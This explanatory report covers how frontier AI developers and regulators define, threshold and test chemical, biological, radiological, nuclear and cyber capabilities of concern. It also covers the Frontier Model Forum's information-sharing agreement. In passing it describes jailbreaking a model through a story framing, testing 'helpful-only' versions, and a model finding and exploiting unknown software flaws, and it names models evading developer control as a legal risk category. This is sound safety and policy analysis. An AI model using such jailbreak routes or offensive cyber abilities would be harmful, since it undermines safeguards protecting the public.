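# Frontier AI capabilities of concern: how chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber capabilities are tested for, and why developers share what they find

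## What counts as a capability of concern

A capability of concern is an ability of a frontier AI model that could cause large-scale harm to society. The two usual examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced cyber capability. Advanced cyber capability means finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, or carrying out multi-step attacks on them, at or above the level of skilled professionals. Developers test new models for these abilities, and since 2025 a group of competing companies has had an agreement to share their findings with one another through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-funded non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

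The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (March 2025) defines capabilities of concern as "frontier AI capabilities that have the potential to cause large-scale harm to society". Its examples are capabilities related to the development of CBRN threats, offensive cyberattacks, and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to carry out long tasks without a person directing each step.

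Four of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) on July 26, 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). In their joint announcement, which Google also published as *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised to set up "trusted, secure mechanisms for sharing information" among companies, governments and others with a stake in AI safety. The firms signed the agreement twenty months later. The FMF says its staff spent the last year of that period working out with the members' experts and lawyers which information a voluntary exchange should cover and what legal protection it needed. Meanwhile, they tried a more modest form of sharing, in which the FMF helped to notify researchers at the other firms after Anthropic published several ways of getting around a model's protections and after OpenAI published reports on misuse of its systems.

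### The words of the definition

"Frontier" is the least stable word in the phrase. The Forum's founders used it in 2023 for models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, that excludes every model already on the market, including the most advanced. The UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for that year's AI Safety Summit, uses the more practical wording "match or exceed". It also excludes powerful but narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and cannot do a wide range of other work. A frontier model in this sense is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Because that level keeps rising, an ability that only the best model has this year may be common in two years, even though the weapon or attack it relates to has not changed.

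"Capability" refers to what a model can do, whether or not anyone has done harm with it. A developer can discover a capability in a test months before the public gets access to the model. Risk also depends on who can reach the model, what they want and what obstacles they face. A model that only a few dozen employees can use may have the same capability as one open to millions, but with far less risk of misuse by outsiders. Capabilities can also be hard to detect. The UK paper noted that researchers and users often found abilities that pre-release tests had missed, and that better prompts, added tools or a little further training could bring out new ones at low cost.

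The FMF does not say how many deaths or how much financial loss would count as "large-scale". This probably matters little for a voluntary exchange among a handful of firms, because a company that is unsure about a finding can ask, or share it anyway. The FMF relies on the three examples and on a general restriction to national security and public safety to keep the exchange focused. Its May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, defends the narrow scope on the practical grounds that a short list of subjects brings together the teams building technical fixes for those risks and gives them information they can act on. A law with penalties needs a more precise definition, and the legal definitions discussed below show the drawbacks of providing one.

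The word "society" excludes harms to only one user or the developer, such as bad medical advice to a single patient or the loss of a company's own source code. On its own, the word would also include slower damage, such as the job losses, biased decisions and spread of false information grouped under "societal harms" in the UK paper. But the FMF's examples suggest that its members mean something more sudden and violent.

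### A flaw, an attack and an ability

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that member firms exchange: capabilities of concern, vulnerabilities and threats. People outside the field easily confuse the three.

A vulnerability is a weakness in a model or in its protections. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous question when asked directly but answer it when the question is part of a short story. This technique is a jailbreak, and it exploits a flaw in the model's training or in the filters around it.

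A threat is an attempt to break into a frontier model or tamper with it. Suppose a developer's security staff see a hacking group trying stolen passwords on the servers that hold the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Even if the model has no flaw, other firms need a description of the attackers and their methods, since the same group may target them next.

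A capability of concern is something the model can do. Suppose that in a routine test a new model finds an unknown security flaw in widely used software and writes a working program to exploit it. This is concerning because the model did the task well, even though it didn't malfunction and nobody attacked it.

In practice the three depend on one another. Developers use refusals, input and output filters, account monitoring and access limits as safeguards against misuse of a capable model. These safeguards control who can use the model's abilities but do not remove them. A jailbreak that would only be an embarrassment in a model with little knowledge of chemistry could therefore be a public danger in one with a specialist's knowledge. Theft of the weights is worse, because the thief can run the model on other machines, without the developer's filters and monitoring. A firm that hears about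 a jailbreak of a rival's model needs some idea of what that model can do before it can judge how urgent the news is.

### Why CBRN and cyber come first

One reason these capabilities cause concern is the severity of the harm they could do. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, wrote an example of a safety policy that a developer might adopt under European rules. In it, METR singles out risks whose effects can cascade, whose impact is out of proportion to the effort behind them, or which are hard to contain once they begin. Infectious agents spread between people and malicious code spreads between machines, so a small group can do disproportionate damage. Chemical and radiological weapons fit the description less well because they do not reproduce. They are included partly because governments have long planned for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons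 together.

Both fields are also dual use, because the same knowledge serves legitimate work and harm. A question about how a virus enters human cells may come from someone designing a vaccine. A request to search a program for security holes may come from its owner, who wants to close them. If a model refused everything on these subjects, biologists and security engineers would lose a tool they use every day. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recognise that reducing biological risk while keeping a model useful for medicine takes more technical effort than blunter methods do, according to the opening recitals of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Dual-use requests are also now one of the main subjects the Frontier Model Forum's members work on together. According to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, it has used the agreement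 to develop guidance on model outputs, and data for testing them, for such requests in biology and cybersecurity.

The remaining reason is that few people know how to make a mass-casualty weapon or break into a well-defended network, and most of those who know how don't want to. This scarcity of expertise is a barrier today, and a model that supplies the expertise could lower it. An early version of METR's example policy describes the cyber risk in these terms, as attacks so sophisticated that they usually require "well-resourced human experts".

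The standard term for the effect is uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the other means already available. If a student with a search engine and a library gets halfway through a task, and a similar student who also has a model gets three-quarters of the way, the uplift is the extra quarter, however good the model's answers are. A model may let newcomers do what only specialists could do before, or it may let specialists do more damage than they could unaided. METR includes both forms of uplift in its account of cyber risk. Besides expertise, weapons require equipment, practical skill, and materials that a chatbot cannot supply, such as enriched uranium. A high score on a knowledge test is therefore only weak evidence of uplift on its own.

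Some cyber risks that were once hypothetical have now been documented. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Both examples come from computer security, so they do not directly support fears about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

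CBRN and cyber are fields in which a model might help someone do harm, whereas model autonomy is a way of working that could make harm in any field faster or harder to stop. An autonomous model with strong cyber skills, for example, does not need a skilled operator. The Frontier Model Forum's slides for a May 2026 workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology give only CBRN and advanced cyber capabilities as examples. The organisation's standing description of the agreement still includes autonomy, so the slides probably left it out to save space.

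### Definitions with numbers and lists

Lawmakers in California and drafters in Brussels have written down much the same idea with less freedom of interpretation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, as the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms. Its central term is "catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars of damage to property. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must do one of the following in it:

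- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The corresponding European term is "systemic risk". In a later edition of its example policy, METR (2025) explains it as the risk of foreseeable, large-scale harm to people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and it uses lists where California uses numbers. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must then look for others. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives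 major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes as examples.

| | FMF agreement | California act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | "Large-scale", no figure | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Large-scale, no figure |
| Help with CBRN weapons | Named example | Yes, if expert-level | Fixed list |
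| Cyberattack by a model without human oversight | Named example | Yes | Fixed list |
| Cyberattack by people with a model's help | Named example | No | Fixed list |
| Model acting outside human control | Autonomy is a named example | Yes | Fixed list |
| Harmful manipulation | Not named | Only as unsupervised theft or extortion | Fixed list |
| Accidents, critical sectors, democratic processes | Not named | Only through one of the three routes | Open list |

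A criminal gang could use a model as an expert adviser, follow its suggestions step by step and do two billion dollars of damage to an electricity company. On a plain reading, this attack would fall outside California's definition because people directed it throughout, even though the bill's opening findings mention AI-enabled hacking among the legislators' worries. The FMF's wording clearly covers it, and so does the European category as METR describes it. The single-incident requirement also leaves out harm spread across many smaller incidents. Ten thousand separate frauds of a million dollars each would total ten billion dollars, but none would come near the threshold.

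California's definition, unlike the FMF's, includes a baseline. The act excludes risk from information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. This reflects the idea of uplift, which is what a model adds to what was already within reach. Because the other source cannot be a foundation model, a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. The act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

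The EU code covers the widest range of risks, mainly because it includes manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, neither of which fits the picture of a sudden, deadly disaster. This breadth makes it unclear where the list of risks ends. Signatories agree to resolve doubts in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm, which leaves much to each company's judgement. Companies also set their own risk tiers under the code, much as they set capability thresholds in their own policies.

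All this applies only to models above a certain size, and the thresholds in the two legal texts differ by a factor of ten. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Under the AI Act, the presumption of systemic risk begins at 10^25. Both figures are only rough proxies for what a model can do. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU chapter expected its obligations to fall on about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement included in the European Commission text, they warn that hundreds of models may pass 10^25 within a few years, and they want the Commission to limit the obligations to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

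California's legislators had the opposite worry. They wrote in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk too, and that this may call for another law. Both worries are reasonable, but they conflict, because a definition that moves with the frontier stops covering dangerous abilities as they become common, while a fixed one covers more and more ordinary models. The FMF's open wording avoids the choice but leaves each member to decide what belongs at the frontier. California's full act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to advise the legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

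## How developers set capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, set before testing, at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back the model. Companies publish their thresholds in policies called frontier AI frameworks, which also set out what happens when a model reaches one. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such a policy, and nine of them used capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's act requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The EU code calls for signatories to set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

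### From a fear to a threshold

Developers borrow a technique called threat modelling from computer security and defence planning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes it for cyber risk, and the reasoning carries over to weapons. It comes down to four steps:

1. Name an actor and a harm. Analysts pick severe outcomes by studying past disasters, such as the NotPetya malware attack of 2017, and by consulting specialists. They write down what skills, tools and money they assume the actor has.
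2. List the stages the actor must complete, which security staff call a kill chain.
3. Find the stage at which most such actors fail for lack of skill.
4. State what level of help from a model would get them past it.

Suppose the actor is a small criminal gang and the harm is a week-long shutdown of a regional hospital network. The gang has to get into the network, take over more machines and disable them before anyone notices. It can get in with stolen passwords it buys, but it has nobody who can move through a well-defended network undetected. The threshold should then describe a model that can do this. A model that can only write convincing fraudulent emails would fall below it.

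Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines each level as the minimal set of capabilities that a model needs for one of the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. The method depends heavily on the third step, identifying what stops the attackers. If analysts misjudge this, they will write a threshold for the wrong skill, and a model could remove the real obstacle without reaching the threshold. The Forum therefore advises firms to revise their threat models as attackers change their methods.

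Developers also need warning before a model reaches a threshold, because models improve between rounds of testing. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to flag models that might reach a critical level before their next full assessment. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a sixfold buffer. The company dropped that figure in 2024 because the science of testing was not advanced enough to justify a precise number.

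### The wording, company by company

The tables below condense the thresholds of the Forum's six member firms, staying close to the original wording. They use version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, 2025, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025. For Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, the weapons thresholds use the wording METR recorded in December 2025, and the cyber thresholds use the wording the Forum recorded in January 2026. CB-1 and CB-2 are short names for Anthropic's two chemical and biological thresholds.

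**Chemical and biological weapons (all CBRN weapons at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon)**

| Developer | Level | What the model makes possible | Known or novel harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree, get significant help to make or obtain and use weapons with catastrophic potential | Known |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | A well-resourced team develops and deploys a weapon without the world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit | Novel |
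| OpenAI | High | Novices with basic relevant training get meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, to create a threat | Known |
| OpenAI | Critical | An expert develops a highly dangerous new threat, or the model with connected equipment completes the whole production cycle without people | Novel; the automated route also covers known, regulated threats |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources get uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI | Either |
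| Meta | Outcome 1 | Low- and moderate-skill actors gain medium-impact weapons | Known |
| Meta | Outcome 2 | High-skill actors gain high-impact biological weapons | Equivalent to known |
| Meta | Outcome 3 | High-skill actors develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities | Novel |
| Microsoft | High | Meaningful uplift for a medium-skill actor with a known threat, or for an expert with a novel one | Either |
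| Microsoft | Critical | Much lower barriers for a low-skill actor with a known threat, or meaningful uplift for an expert with a highly dangerous novel one | Either |
| Amazon | Critical capability threshold | Malicious actors get guidance in developing weapons | Not specified |

**Cyber operations**

| Developer | Level | What the model does or makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None in version 3.4 | Version 2.2 covered significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks |
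| OpenAI | High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up operations, by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and use of relevant vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI | Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without people, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
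| Meta | Cyber 1 | Breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish, automatically |
| Meta | Cyber 2 | Finds and reliably exploits critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them |
| Meta | Cyber 3 | Causes widespread economic damage through fraud and scams at scale |
| Microsoft | High | Gives low- to medium-skill actors meaningful uplift in highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
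| Microsoft | Critical | Gives low-skill actors meaningful uplift in exploiting major vulnerabilities, or lets well-resourced experts carry out novel attacks on hardened targets |
| Amazon | Critical capability threshold | Gives moderately skilled actors material uplift in discovering valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation |

For chemical and biological weapons, most of the companies set one threshold for novices and another for experts. Google DeepMind sorts people by resources instead of skill, so a novice and an expert with equally little money fall into the same group. The thresholds now rarely mention states. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for help to "moderately resourced state programs", but the company's CB-2 threshold now describes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. Anthropic (2026) last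 revised that threshold in May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern". In cyber, the Forum points out that company frameworks generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who may be able to do the most damage. Several cyber thresholds describe attacks that the model carries out without a human once it has been given a goal.

None of the six firms gives a number for how much help is too much. Instead, they use the words "significant", "meaningful" or "material". CB-2 is more concrete because it refers to replacing a specialist, and testers can at least picture whether a team with the model could do the specialist's part of the work.

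OpenAI distinguishes most clearly between known and novel harms. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that a model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at Critical could open routes without precedent. Doctors and health authorities can prepare for a known disease, but they may have no test or treatment for a new one. Anthropic is concerned about new weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. The cyber counterpart of a novel weapon is a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't know about and so have not fixed. According to the Forum, nearly every member firm treats the discovery of zero-days as a marker of serious risk.

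Companies define their capability levels differently. Microsoft rates a model High if it gives an expert meaningful help with a novel weapon, while OpenAI addresses novel threats only at its Critical level. Companies also differ in which harms they cover. Anthropic's current thresholds exclude radiological, nuclear and cyber capabilities, and OpenAI lists radiological and nuclear risk among the subjects it is still studying. To interpret a claim that a model is "below the threshold", a reader needs to know which company's threshold is meant and whether that company has one for the harm in question.

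### The quantity behind the words

Google DeepMind's phrase about added expected harm comes closest to naming what all of these thresholds try to capture. In its simplest form:

**added expected harm = number of attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × harm per success**

Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 people a year attempt an attack. If 0.1% succeed without the model and 0.3% succeed with it, the model raises the number of successful attacks from one to three. The added expected harm is those two extra successes multiplied by the harm from each. Knowing only that the model triples the success rate is not enough to tell whether the added harm is minor or catastrophic, because that also depends on the number of attempts and the harm from each success.

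The formula simplifies by holding the number of attempts and the harm per success constant. More people may try an attack if a model makes it look easy. A model that helps experts design something new may increase the harm per success without changing the success rate. Thresholds for novices mostly guard against more attempts and a higher success rate, while those for novel weapons guard against greater harm per success.

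Cyberattacks and biological attacks sit at opposite ends of this calculation. The figures below are again invented.

| | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100,000 | 10 |
| Success rate without the model | 2% | 1% |
| Success rate with the model | 2.5% | 2% |
| Extra successes per year | 500 | 0.1 |
| Harm per success | $200,000 | 1 million deaths |
| Added expected harm per year | $100 million | 100,000 deaths |

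In the cyber column, an increase of half a percentage point in the success rate causes 500 extra break-ins a year. Victims and security firms would probably notice the rise within months, and the developer could respond. In the biology column, the model doubles the success rate, but this adds an average of one attack every ten years, so in any given year there would most likely be no attack. A developer therefore can't wait for incidents to show that a biological threshold is wrong. It has to base the threshold on tests and set it low enough to cover help to a beginner.

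Almost any good programming assistant would meet a cyber threshold that low. Companies mostly set theirs at capabilities that would multiply the number of attacks, such as full automation, or increase the harm from each one, such as success against hardened targets. If a system's owners use the same model to find and fix flaws first, attackers could end up succeeding less often than if neither side had it. Biological vulnerabilities can't be fixed as quickly. The Forum says firms must weigh these benefits to defenders, but it leaves open how to count small amounts of help to very large numbers of novices. Meta's threshold for scams at scale is one attempt to do so.

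A company could in principle set a limit on expected harm instead of describing capabilities in words. The Forum calls this a risk threshold and considers it hard to apply reliably, because nobody can estimate the inputs well. For biological attacks, even the number of attempts is largely guesswork. Training computation, the measure used in the California and EU rules, is far easier to measure but only a rough proxy. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two and have become the most common type of threshold in cyber.

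### Without the model, but with what else?

The success rate "without the model" depends on what else the attacker can use, and the companies make different assumptions about this. OpenAI compares its High biological threshold with the tools available in 2021. For CB-2, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind assumes the attacker has no generative AI. Amazon's cyber threshold has no fixed date and requires uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools, so its baseline rises whenever someone else publicly releases a better tool.

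In the invented example, three companies might offer equally capable models, any one of which raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. Each model could add two successful attacks a year compared with a world without AI, but none compared with a world that already has the other two models, because an attacker turned away by one company can go to another. All three companies could truthfully claim that their own product makes no difference, even though the three products together account for two extra attacks a year.

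A fixed baseline closes this loophole, but the developer may then have to restrict help that anyone can get elsewhere, which inconveniences honest users and barely slows an attacker. The comparison also becomes harder to run each year as ordinary search engines and software incorporate AI.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic define at least some thresholds against a fixed baseline, but when they decide how to respond to a model that reaches one, they allow a baseline that changes with other developers' models. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If similar models have few protections, it reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. If Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and goes ahead partly on these grounds, its published risk report must compare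 its models and protections with those of competitors. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

This two-stage arrangement seems better than a moving threshold because the public learns that a model is dangerous in absolute terms before hearing why the company released it anyway. But it still lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else. California's definition of catastrophic risk is stricter on this point because it leaves rival models out of the baseline.

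### Room for judgement

Because the companies have not agreed on what "significant" uplift means, each decides for itself when a model has reached a threshold. The Forum acknowledges that this makes their conclusions hard to compare. Microsoft justifies its qualitative thresholds by saying that the science is young and models differ. METR found that xAI and Magic, two developers outside the Forum, rely more on numerical benchmark scores. Scores are easier to check, but someone still has to judge how much a model with a given score would help an attacker.

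Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard thresholds can be to word. It doesn't concern weapons or cyberattacks, but the company has documented its difficulties unusually well. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic specified progress. In July it revised the text again to say that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were merely offsetting a slowdown from other causes.

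On November 10, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing and compares it with a company document dated one day earlier, in which Anthropic judged that its newest released model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the filing was about a trend rather than a particular model. But a reader of the threshold's original wording could hardly have predicted that the company would meet it in this way.

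The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called version 2 of the framework not much of a commitment, expressed particular concern about the cyber thresholds, and complained that OpenAI had not worked out what it would do when a model reached Critical. Later events supported the last complaint. OpenAI had set the threshold in advance, as the method requires, but it worked out much of its response only after early evidence in August 2026 that its Astra model might reach the Critical cyber level. OpenAI then paused part of its training while it strengthened its protections, and conceded in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than the existing framework. By November it had introduced safety reviews at each stage from training to release, described in its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

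### When a developer rewrites its own rules

California requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, which they write and can revise. Revisions can make a policy stricter, as when Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in April 2026 for significant risks, including in CBRN, that may appear below its critical levels. The most important revision that made a policy less strict is Anthropic's rewrite of February 24, 2026.

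Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. This commitment did not depend on what other companies did. Version 3.0 split it into a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and a set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic aspires to follow the recommendations but writes that it cannot commit to doing so alone.

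At CB-2, for example, Anthropic recommends that the industry use protections strong enough that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get around a model's safeguards reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses for CB-1, applied to a wider range of uses, and work on early detection that it will share with policymakers.

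The company's reason is a collective action problem. Total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine the pace of development. The careful company also loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Google DeepMind makes a milder version of the point in its framework, noting that some protections benefit society much less unless all the relevant developers adopt them.

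Anthropic retained two promises to delay. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every relevant competitor can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Both promises apply only to models past the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that reached CB-2 but not that threshold would trigger neither.

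Press coverage focused on what Anthropic had removed from its policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026), and Transformer headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The objection behind these headlines has force, because a promise to stop matters most when a developer has strong reasons to continue. Those reasons are strongest when rivals are close behind, and the new policy no longer requires a pause in that situation. If every developer reasons the same way, each will wait for the others and none will stop. A company that can drop a promise when keeping it becomes difficult also gives outsiders less reason to rely on its next one.

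In its defence, Anthropic has taken on new duties. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and it must obtain an outside review when a report covers models past the AI research threshold and leaves out important information. It also reserved the right to pause in cases that the policy does not cover, and it has since done so. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*, reports that the company postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its security and safeguards. According to Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, no incident prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable but that developers should slow down. He now wants legislation that would make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory.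 Under his proposal, a regulator could block a model whose risks it found unacceptable, whatever threshold the developer had set for itself.

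## How a capability assessment is carried out and read

A threshold is useful only if the developer can tell whether a model has reached it. Developers find out through a capability assessment, which combines tests of the model with expert judgement about what the results mean. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from April 2025, describes three common methods. The methods lower in the table cost more but give more direct evidence.

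| Method | What assessors do | What would show that the risk is acceptable | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative assessment | Compare the new model's scores with those of a model they have already assessed | The new model is weaker than one that was safe without safeguards, or similar to one whose safeguards it will share | Days, mostly automated |
| Bottleneck assessment | Test for a skill whose absence holds attackers back, according to experts | The model lacks the skill | A few days to a couple of weeks, longer after a worrying result |
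| Threat simulation | Have people or the model work through much of an attack scenario, using harmless stand-ins | The model does badly, or adds little to people's success rate | Often too expensive to repeat for every model |

For a model behind the frontier, comparison with an earlier model is often enough. Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable existing model. A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a new model. Two models released in early September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, needed much more work, and their system cards show most of the steps of a full assessment.

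### The steps in order

Assessors begin by choosing when to test. People with few resources can misuse a model on a large scale only after its release, so tests for that risk can wait until shortly before launch. The Frontier Model Forum recommends earlier tests for abilities that could do damage inside the company or that would be especially dangerous if a sophisticated group stole the weights. It also recommends testing earlier when a developer expects a large jump in ability. Anthropic tests several snapshots (copies of the model saved during training) and bases its final judgement on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it.

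Developers next need a version of the model suitable for testing. The public version refuses many dangerous questions, which hides what it can do, and a determined user might get past the refusals with a jailbreak or cheap retraining. Developers therefore keep "helpful-only" versions that lack the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for its expert exercises and several automated tests, though even that version occasionally refused.

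When OpenAI tests a version that refuses, it also reports a cautious upper estimate that counts every refusal as correct. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra got 63.3% on 60 multiple-choice questions about obscure laboratory know-how, or 90.0% with refusals counted as correct. Only the second score was above the experts' mark of 80%.

A later release allowed a rough check on this correction. In October 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model with the same weights as Astra but looser limits on what it answers. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model scored 78.3% on the same questions before the correction and 85.0% after. Its corrected score was lower than Astra's, probably because the correction had given Astra credit for refused questions that it would have got wrong.

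Assessors then try to bring out the model's full ability through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training, a process called elicitation. The right amount depends on the attacker in the threat model, since a state laboratory can put more effort into a model than a lone student. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model had to predict how well RNA sequences performed an unknown function and design better ones. It had two hours of tool use and a budget of one million tokens, the word fragments a model processes. Anthropic then repeated the test with 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, and Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure.

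Automated tests usually come before work with experts because they are quick and easy to repeat, but they cover only short, well-defined tasks. Specialists therefore try to misuse the model themselves, which is known as red teaming. Anthropic asked its specialists to rate the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With so few raters, one person's experience can considerably change the overall impression.

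A score also needs a human baseline. On a set of virology questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, 36 virologists averaged only 22.1%, so a model that gets half of them right is doing very well. OpenAI usually sets its mark near the level of the top fifth of experts. One of its baselines comes from just 12 people, so the mark depends on how a few of them did. A baseline also depends on whether the experts could look things up, how long they had and what they were paid. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help it set the marks for its newest biology tests, and it admits that setting them was difficult.

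The last steps are to make a decision and document it. Most developers keep the assessors separate from the team that builds the model, and the Frontier Model Forum sees a case for giving the final decision to someone outside both groups. Some assessors write down their methods and scoring rules in advance so that nobody can change the standard after seeing the results. This isn't always practical, because flaws in a new test often show up only when somebody runs it.

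Outside testers may also test a model before its launch. SecureBio (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* that it got access to that model on October 26, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. SecureBio had found that an early variant, tested with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading safety screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all.

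### Ruling out and ruling in

Assessors can firmly conclude that a model falls short of a capability threshold, which rules the capability out, or that it has reached the threshold, which rules the capability in. The two conclusions need different tests. If a weapon requires a certain skill and a novice still can't manage it with the model's help, the model is below the threshold, however well it does elsewhere. Success on the same test shows only that one obstacle has been removed, so Anthropic calls its RNA test an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient".

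To rule a capability in, a developer needs a test that closely resembles the whole harmful task. In August 2026, early evidence meant only that OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for its Astra model, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. By September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. During the tests, the model had found two previously unknown software flaws and used them in working attacks, which is close to the ability that the threshold describes.

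Many results fall in between, and developers then often treat the threshold as reached. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give a dangerous level of help with weapons, and it released the model in 2025 with the stronger safeguards meant for that level. It treats newer models as having CB-1 capabilities and still describes this as conservative. OpenAI put Astra at High for biology as a precaution after the model exceeded the expert marks on three of four tests. The company adds that trials in real laboratories might change this conclusion.

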